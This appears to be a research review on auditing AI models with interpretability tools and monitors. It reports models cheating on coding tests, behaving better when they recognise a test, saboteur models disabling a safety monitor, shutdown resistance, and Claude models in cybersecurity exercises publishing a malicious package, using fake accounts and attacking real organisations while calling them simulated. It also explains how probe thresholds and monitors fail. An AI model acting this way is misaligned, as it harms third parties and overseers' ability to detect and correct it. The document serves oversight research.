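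A tool can also distract the agent from an approach that already works. With Petri's results, the agent discovered a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it pursued ideas from the Petri summaries instead. Steering towards honesty did more damage, since the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

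In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. A grader who knows the answer would recognise the clue at once, but an investigator has to pick it out from many irrelevant features and then think of a suitable test.

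The agent also misread evidence written in plain English. Petri's summaries of another model described it growing more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Making a tool's output more readable would therefore close only part of the gap.

### Traces of the planting

A planted behaviour provides a known answer, but the training that plants it may also leave clues that a natural fault would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such clues in 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single subject either by them or by other researchers. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

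The averages revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

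An AI agent received these results and could send five prompts to both versions of a model. It identified at least the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, and also got most of the details right for 30%. The best agent without the results could send 50 prompts, and it identified at least the general aim for 39% of the models and got most of the details right for 1%.

The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced three models' activations along the telltale direction with those of the original model. All three became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the direction reflected overfitting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few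 or no such traces.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that this remedy is unreliable. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small open models, using seven training methods. They then adjusted the training so that all model versions with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might seem to work better on one version only because that version shows the behaviour more often.

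Even so, the tools' performance varied greatly from one version to another. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. Two other changes lowered the oracles' accuracy more consistently. When the researchers inserted the behaviour into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it at the end, the oracles usually did worse, with an average accuracy of 10.8%. The researchers also had models with planted behaviours write answers, then trained other models on those answers. These models showed the behaviour about as often as the first, but the oracles' average accuracy was only 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for the models that had learned it directly.

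These models had about a billion parameters, and the behaviours included a fondness for Italian food, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger models or more serious faults. But the results make it hard to interpret a success rate from a single kind of planted model. Karvonen and colleagues reported that their activation oracles beat other interpretability methods at extracting secrets from fine-tuned models. That ranking may well be correct for those models, but it may be little evidence of how the methods would compare on a fault that emerged from ordinary training. Most of the best results in the *Lottery* experiments also required the original model for comparison, and many real models have no natural counterpart without the fault.

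### A test on behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026 Adam Karvonen, who had also led the work on activation oracles, joined Ong and colleagues in publishing a test that involves no planting. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they collected odd things that models do in ordinary conversations and found the causes by experiment, using a procedure called CHIVE.

A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers, "max" and "min". It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9.

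CHIVE has the model answer each prompt 30 times, and Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of the 30 answers. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, suspected that the parameter names had misled Gemma, because "max" sounds like an upper limit. When the investigator changed only the two names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, caused the mistake too, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

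The experiment reduced the error rate from 87% to 3% and revealed the cause without anyone looking inside Gemma. The researchers then used such experiments to test whether interpretability tools could have predicted the results. They turned each experiment into a claim that a particular change to the prompt would alter how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, false if it was at most 15, and discarded it otherwise. Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so without this gap, chance would decide many labels. The claim about renaming the parameters is true, with a change of 83 points. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had considered each one worth testing.

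A second AI agent saw the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It could read Gemma's activations but could not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would amount to running the experiment. The scores below are AUROC over 1,294 claims about Gemma. AxBench used the same measure for detection, and 0.5 is what guessing would score.

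| Agent that makes the prediction | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool uses and the amount of output, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but the tools still didn't improve predictions.

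The agents took the tools' output into account. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. An agent had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that a chatbot has to answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can write and models that can't, so the agent lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. This was the right direction, because the reminder didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

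In another case the NLA misled the agent. Someone asked about the goals that video streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Because xQc is one, the agent concluded that Gemma had come up with the name itself and that the default setting was irrelevant. The agent's estimate for a true claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Without the NLA, the agent had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

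The NLA's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Another language model looked for explicit causal statements in the NLA output for 479 true claims and found them for only 3, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token, not just those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and added almost nothing to what the agent could infer from the conversation.

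Because the agent rarely saw a stated cause, it tended to conclude that the change would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

### Why planted and natural behaviours give different results

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. AuditBench found that white-box tools helped on average with only one of four types of target and that SAEs helped little with any of them, and CHIVE found no benefit. But interpretability tools did help the agents that investigated the model from the first blind game, and activation oracles were good at extracting secrets from fine-tuned models.

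Karvonen and colleagues think that traces of narrow fine-tuning explain much of the difference. When a model hides a secret word, a good strategy is to read which concepts are active just before it replies and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. A similar strategy works on the reward-model objective. It fails on randomNum because the names "max" and "min" are in plain view, and the hard part is to see that they matter. This explanation fits the *Lottery* experiments, where the same oracles did much worse once the researchers planted a behaviour in a less obvious way. It also means that whether a fault is planted or natural may not be the important difference, because a natural fault that comes from one strange batch of training data could leave a readable trace too.

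The ban on interventions is a less convincing explanation, because activation oracles only read activations and had succeeded on planted secrets under the same restriction. The ban did, however, exclude steering, one of the two best white-box tools in AuditBench, and it kept the agent from testing its ideas the way a real investigator would.

The tools may be too weak. They could fail to report causes that are present in the activations, or the causes may be visible only in the weights and circuits that connect one activation to the next. In the second case, an attribution graph might work where a description of a single activation doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues did not test an attribution graph, so their result is not evidence for or against methods that trace causes directly.

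Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that the information is easy to reach. They trained two small models to predict the outcomes of CHIVE experiments, each on experiments about itself and, separately, on experiments about the other model. A model that could draw on its own internal state should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did with the same training, but it did not. Both predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. More training data might still reveal an advantage in self-prediction, and other researchers have found one in a narrower test.

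Another objection is that CHIVE tests the tools on the wrong kind of question. A developer who wants to know whether renaming two parameters will prevent a mistake can rename them and see what happens. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars and is much more reliable than any of the tools. The researchers also kept only behaviours with a clear cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. Developers need interpretability most for questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had internally classified the situation as a likely test, with no sign of this in its output.

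Karvonen and colleagues accept this but point out that nobody can check a tool's answer to that question. Researchers can only test the tool on similar questions whose answers are known, and failure on those is a bad sign for the harder ones. That inference seems right for explanations of what caused a model's behavior. It is less clear for claims that a model merely represents something, such as the suspicion that it is being tested. In CHIVE, the tools' output usually mentioned the relevant concepts but lacked the connection between them.

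The researchers also found less benefit than one might expect from another proposed use of the tools, which is to suggest explanations that investigators then test by other means. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a model's behaviour, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. But if a language model can produce the right idea from the behaviour alone, an NLA is more useful for noticing a behaviour in the first place or for choosing between ideas, and CHIVE found that it didn't help with choosing.

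The traces seem to explain most of the conflict, and the choice of question explains some of the rest. Investigators have better reason to rely on these tools to find out whether a model is representing something unexpected than to find out why it gave a particular answer.

### What AI investigators can show about human overseers

The investigators in these experiments were AI agents, except in the first blind game. Sheshadri and colleagues could therefore run the same agent thousands of times with different tools, whereas a person who has learned a model's secret can't investigate it again. Developers also use agents in their own audits, so the results are direct evidence of whether the tools help in that setting.

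These results are only indirect evidence about human overseers. If a tool's output almost never contains the cause of a behaviour, a person can't find it there either, so this part of the CHIVE result should carry over to people. The tool-to-agent gap may not carry over. A programmer who saw features for competitive programming problems might have thought to check for cheating on tests, which Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't think to do. But the programmer might just as well have given up after reading a hundred irrelevant features, or accepted a wrong label as readily as the student auditors accepted their assistants' verdicts.

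*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) shows how much a person can add to an automated audit. Researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor the models were supposed to repair, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor tested all five in about 2,100 conversations each and wrote reports. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

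Bowman classified all five models correctly, while the automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to do harm, but this evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Neither Bowman nor the auditor used white-box tools. The test involved only one expert and three saboteurs that made no effort to hide, so it doesn't show how well people would do in general. An agent with better instructions might also have read the same conversations.

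Researchers could use the AuditBench models to test people more systematically. The models are public, and because there are 14 behaviours, one person could investigate several models without already knowing the answer. Researchers could randomly assign each person a tool for each model, and include the versions that hide their behaviour best. They could then see whether people use the evidence from SAEs and activation oracles better than Haiku did.

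## Developers' investigations of their own frontier models

A developer that examines its own newest model has no planted behaviour to check its conclusions against, so its report is more like a medical case report, a detailed description of one patient. Such reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant. But the developer chooses which cases to publish and has an interest in how they turn out. It also rarely asks a second team to investigate the same case without interpretability tools, so readers can't tell how much could have been found without them.

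### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented situations that tempt an AI system to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. An inspection is coming, but a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the evidence without leaving a record. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the situations, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none.

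This perfect score was hard to trust, because in more than 80% of its replies the model wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, notes that models rarely do harm when they say they are being tested. Grading only the other replies might not have solved the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The researchers instead examined the model's activations, in what Anthropic believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release.

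#### What training had changed

The researchers trained an SAE on a copy of the model saved during training, then compared how strongly its features responded in an early copy and in the final model. On several tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional material were among the ten that had grown most. The "fake or suspicious content" feature grew most on the 100 situations described above. For those situations, the researchers measured features only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have caused the growth. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

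A second method used only the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token. It exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

For example, if "test" scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one, α = 1 raises its score to 4. When the researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 this way, the model wrote about being tested more often and earlier in its replies. This method and the replies themselves both showed, without the SAE, that awareness of tests had grown. The SAE added evidence that the model registers something artificial before it starts writing.

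#### Subtracting the suspicion

To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, and four were steering vectors, each built from a single pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then subtracted one direction at a time, at every token, while the model repeated the tests.

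| Test | Replies that mention a test, without steering | Bad actions without steering | Bad actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Chances to assist financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% is the highest result from the 14 directions. Most of the others gave either zero or between 1% and 5%. Even the highest result stayed below Sonnet 4's 11%, and on research sabotage Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Awareness of tests therefore seems to explain some of the improvement over Sonnet 4, but far from all of it.

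In the situation with the leaked techniques, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. After the researchers subtracted a direction for "undergoing testing", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test contributed to the refusal. But the steered model wrote nothing about whether deleting the files was right. This omission is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering, so the intervention may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

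#### Ruling out side effects

Any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers discarded garbled replies and repeated the experiment with ten random SAE features, subtracted at the same strength as the chosen ones. Subtracting the random features reduced talk of tests by less and never produced a bad action. This is a good control for the SAE features, but a weaker one for the directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers scaled those differently and did not match them to the random features in size.

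Random features can't rule out Google DeepMind's concern that a direction for "this is a test" also represents something about ethics. According to the system card, the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the SAE features don't seem to be about ethics. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. The financial-crime test offers somewhat better evidence, because the model seldom mentioned a test there and steering produced no bad actions. If steering had damaged the model's ethics in general, some misbehaviour would probably have appeared on that test too, unless its temptations were easier to resist.

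A model's behaviour under strong steering may differ from its normal behaviour. To study normal behaviour, the researchers took 1,000 replies from the early copy, which occasionally misbehaved without steering. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the strength of four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. These features therefore explain little of why the model misbehaves in some ordinary runs and not in others.

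The early copy also reacted more strongly to steering than the final model, and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Later training must have improved the model in ways that don't depend on these directions.

In a further experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the steered model. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature subtracted, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that it was breaking the policy. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model went along with a bad instruction or a tempting set-up rather than pursuing aims of its own. The researchers suspect that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles. They found no growth in features related to deception, but say this doesn't rule out deception.

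#### Why two short prompts were enough

According to Google DeepMind, SAEs did not improve on a direction from a single pair of prompts. The system card doesn't rank SAE features against prompt-pair directions, and both had effects. In the longer conversations, for instance, one SAE feature and one prompt pair each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers also used different strengths for the two, so a small difference in their effects would mean little.

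The simple method's success isn't surprising, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to suppress. Some of the SAE features they tried, such as "living in a simulation or dream", only partly match the idea of an AI system being tested. The SAE had been more useful earlier, when the researchers were asking what had changed in the model.

#### Later models

Anthropic has continued to look for unspoken awareness of tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found it in about 29% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, though the model's written reasoning in them did not mention it. Discarding only the transcripts that mention a test would therefore have missed all of these. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish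 tests from real use, but this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Developers need to measure both awareness and its effect on behaviour, since a model can recognise a test and behave the same anyway.

### Attacks on real systems during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data, the "flag", from a practice target. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

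The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that a user at its fictional target regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name and succeeded after a long search for an email address that PyPI would accept. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's machine leaked access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

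At first Anthropic took the model at its word. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this reading and said that it should not have relied only on the models' own statements. The new assessment used five kinds of evidence about Mythos 5:

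| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning during the incident | It described 72% of what it encountered as simulated, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet only three times (1%) |
| The same material, shown piece by piece to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Questions inserted at different points | Admissions of possible real-world harm peaked at about 88% just after it chose its plan, and later fell to near zero for much of the run |
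| Reruns with added signs of a real system, just before it committed to the plan | The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went out of bounds about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Activations | In 44 of the 234 actions where it referred to a simulation (19%), a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) described something as real |

The first four kinds use only inputs and outputs, and they provide most of the evidence. Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet but explained them away once it had a plan. Strong hints changed what it wrote more than what it did. It gave up the original route only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

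In another set of reruns, a reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue in the same way.

#### What the activations added

The transcript couldn't show whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down, so the researchers examined its activations. Besides the NLA, they used a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt.

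That caution is justified for reasons beyond NLAs sometimes inventing details. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one that had just loaded. "Real" may only have meant that the page worked. Fresh copies judged most of the material to be real, so the activations could well carry that information even if the model never used it to decide what to do. The 19% is also not evidence of doubt if NLA descriptions use "real" about as often when Claude is in an actual simulation, and the assessment gives no rate for that comparison.

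The NLA also described some of the model's answers to later questions as rationalisations, for example as "building a justification for continuing". It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. Anthropic points out that the NLA may merely have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

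The investigation of a second incident, involving an unreleased research model, came closer to having a control. When its practice target shut down, this model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. When asked whether it would attack a target it knew to be real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on with the task in 210 of those. NLA descriptions consistently indicated rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and the researchers found no such signal in answers where the model stopped. If the comparison was with the remaining 15 answers, the same rate would produce fewer than one signal, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference. The activations showed no sign that this model was hiding doubts, except in one passage of the original run.

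Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote openly that the company was real, and the assessment of its behavior didn't depend on activations. It touched the company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. The figure fell to 23%, mostly harmless reading, when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and to zero when the user explicitly prohibited it. Changing the prompt was enough to show that the model's fault was assuming it had permission.

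#### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that training on deliberately impossible tasks, which reward the model only for accepting failure, reduced it. Early versions of these tasks had seemed to make models lazy, and employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 trained without them, so Anthropic released that version.

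The researchers later continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the copy both started from. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. This is the assessment's most useful result for debugging, because it suggests a fix and includes a comparison. The researchers obtained it by changing the training and grading the model's behaviour.

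### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July 2026. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst of these runs, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

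AISI and Anthropic investigated separately. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation, watched what models did in it and asked them about its limits. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did the same, but to a lesser degree.

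This evidence from behaviour and written reasoning is an outside check on the pattern Anthropic had reported in the earlier incidents. It also shows the gap between what the model could say and what it did more clearly than the NLA's hints of hidden doubt. Asking a question takes little effort and leaves an answer that anyone can read, although Anthropic found that the wording affects the answer. In its own assessment, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that nobody running the test would read them, and in 13% otherwise.

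Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built after its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models improved because they were trained better or because they notice that they are being tested. Transcripts alone may not resolve this, since a model can notice a test without saying so. A steering experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could provide evidence.

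### Explaining one act instead of certifying a model

Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro was an easier case, because the model's written reasoning suggested an explanation and results from a changed prompt supported it. The team regards the study as a first attempt at a more general kind of investigation. For example, a model might add a security hole to the code of an important monitoring system. If it did so to escape control, the developer should raise the alarm and look for the same tendency elsewhere. If it misunderstood the code, the developer still has to prevent a repeat but has less reason to distrust the model's aims. Investigators should therefore gather evidence for and against each explanation of that act, a goal the team describes as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

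Explaining a single act is much easier than certifying a model as safe, which would require showing that it has no dangerous tendency that could appear in any situation, including those nobody has tried. To explain an act, investigators can compare a few specific hypotheses. For example, if the model added the hole because it thought the monitor was out of use, telling it that the monitor is in use should change what it does. The team considers interpretability better suited to suggesting such hypotheses than to proving that a model is aligned.

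Researchers can also test whether a sentence in a model's written reasoning affected its decision, by restarting the model many times from just before and just after that sentence and comparing the results. In an invented example, the model adds the security hole in 20 of 100 runs restarted before it writes "nobody uses this monitor" and in 80 of 100 restarted after it. In that case, the sentence, or the thought it expresses, probably influenced the decision. The DeepMind team warns that restarted runs often take a completely different course, and that a model may react oddly to edited reasoning it would never have written.

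The incidents at Anthropic suggest that "malicious or confused" leaves out an important possibility, which Anthropic calls recklessness. Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence that it was acting on a real system became hard to ignore, so it wasn't simply confused. But Anthropic found no sign that it had aims beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it did, so it doesn't seem to have been scheming either. Investigators who looked only for a hidden plan would have found none and might have missed the recklessness that caused the damage.

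An explanation of one act also reveals little about how often a model would repeat it. The unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which looks like restraint. But when the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original transcript recorded an unusually good outcome. Searches of past behaviour are similarly limited as a guide to what models will do. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but the search covered only what its models had already done, and its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this serious.

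### How to turn case reports into stronger evidence

Researchers could record their predictions before they run an experiment. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, they adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without garbling the replies. They could instead choose the direction and strength using half the situations, write down how much misbehaviour they expect in the other half, and then test that half.

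Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better when it thought a situation was artificial, while Mythos 5 used the same belief to justify attacking in the cybersecurity incidents. If a direction represents only "this is not real", subtracting it should increase misbehaviour in tests like Sonnet 4.5's and reduce it in tests like Mythos 5's. If the direction also represents something about ethics, subtracting it should increase misbehaviour in both. A researcher could test both predictions on a single model.

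Blind analysis would help when evidence is open to interpretation. Anthropic could mix NLA descriptions from the Mythos 5 incident with descriptions from exercises that were actually simulated, then ask analysts to look for signs of hidden doubt without telling them which were which. This would also provide the comparison that the 19% figure lacks. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something, and a blind comparison would at least measure how much their readings differ.

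A developer could also commit to publishing every case that meets a fixed standard, including cases where its tools found nothing. Anthropic says it is drawing up criteria for what it reports and when.

Outsiders can repeat some of the work. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff. Anyone can read the transcript and dispute the company's interpretation, but repeating the analysis of activations requires the model's weights or the developer's help. Other researchers could try the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on an open model, since it needs little more than a pair of prompts and a set of tempting situations. That would test the method's reliability but not Anthropic's conclusions about Claude.

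## Monitoring models in use, and what outsiders can check

Tests before release gave no warning of the attacks by Claude Mythos 5, so developers also need to monitor models in use. A monitor has to flag problems while the model is still working, across millions of conversations, whereas investigators can spend weeks on one transcript after an incident.

### How a probe runs alongside a model

A language model computes activations for every token anyway, so a probe can score them with almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

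The system acts when the probe's score crosses a threshold. Anthropic's version averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a single odd token could stop a harmless conversation.

Training such a probe is harder than it sounds, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry questions, and only one goes on to ask for a weapon. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t by

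wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all tokens s, and τ is a setting, here 1. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 4, the third gets about 96% of the weight. The probe can then give the opening a low score without penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation costs it a lot.

Developers usually combine a probe with a check that uses more compute. In the cascade from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, requests with low probe scores pass, those with very high scores count as attacks, and a language model checks the rest. Anthropic sends every exchange that scores above a threshold to a text classifier and combines the two scores. Developers can also add human review as the last stage.

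### How many alarms there are for each real case

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and in 100 of them someone wants help with a cyberattack. A probe flags 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. If b is the base rate (the share of conversations that are harmful), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

alarms per real case = 1 + f(1 − b) / (d × b)

The table compares this probe with two variations, all with invented numbers:

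| Set-up | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 of 100 | 49,995 | 557 |
| Probe, then a text classifier that confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones | 81 of 100 | 500 | 7 |
| Probe alone, but 10,000 of the million conversations are harmful | 9,000 of 10,000 | 49,500 | 6.5 |

If each alarm takes a minute to review, reviewers would need about 835 hours a day for the first set-up and 10 hours for the second. However, the second stage misses nine real cases, and it works this well only if the classifier can dismiss most of the harmless conversations that set off the probe.

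A false-alarm rate means little without a definition of what counts as one opportunity for an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% rate on each of ten independent checks gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm during a task (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An AI agent that works for hours gives a monitor far more than ten opportunities for a false alarm.

Gao also shows that a monitor can have a good average score and still be useless as an alarm. In one experiment, a monitor predicted whether a small AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent had retrieved. Its AUROC was 0.92, so it usually scored unsafe attempts above safe ones. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. This can happen because AUROC covers all thresholds,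 while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. For two other monitors, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 19% and 20% on new cases.

To set a threshold and be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Gao found that probes substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two other settings, and doesn't conclude that they fail in general.

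### Probes for misuse

Anthropic has published the most detailed comparison of a probe with text classifiers built for the same job. Its testers tried to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from models protected by four systems.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
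| One text classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier combined with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

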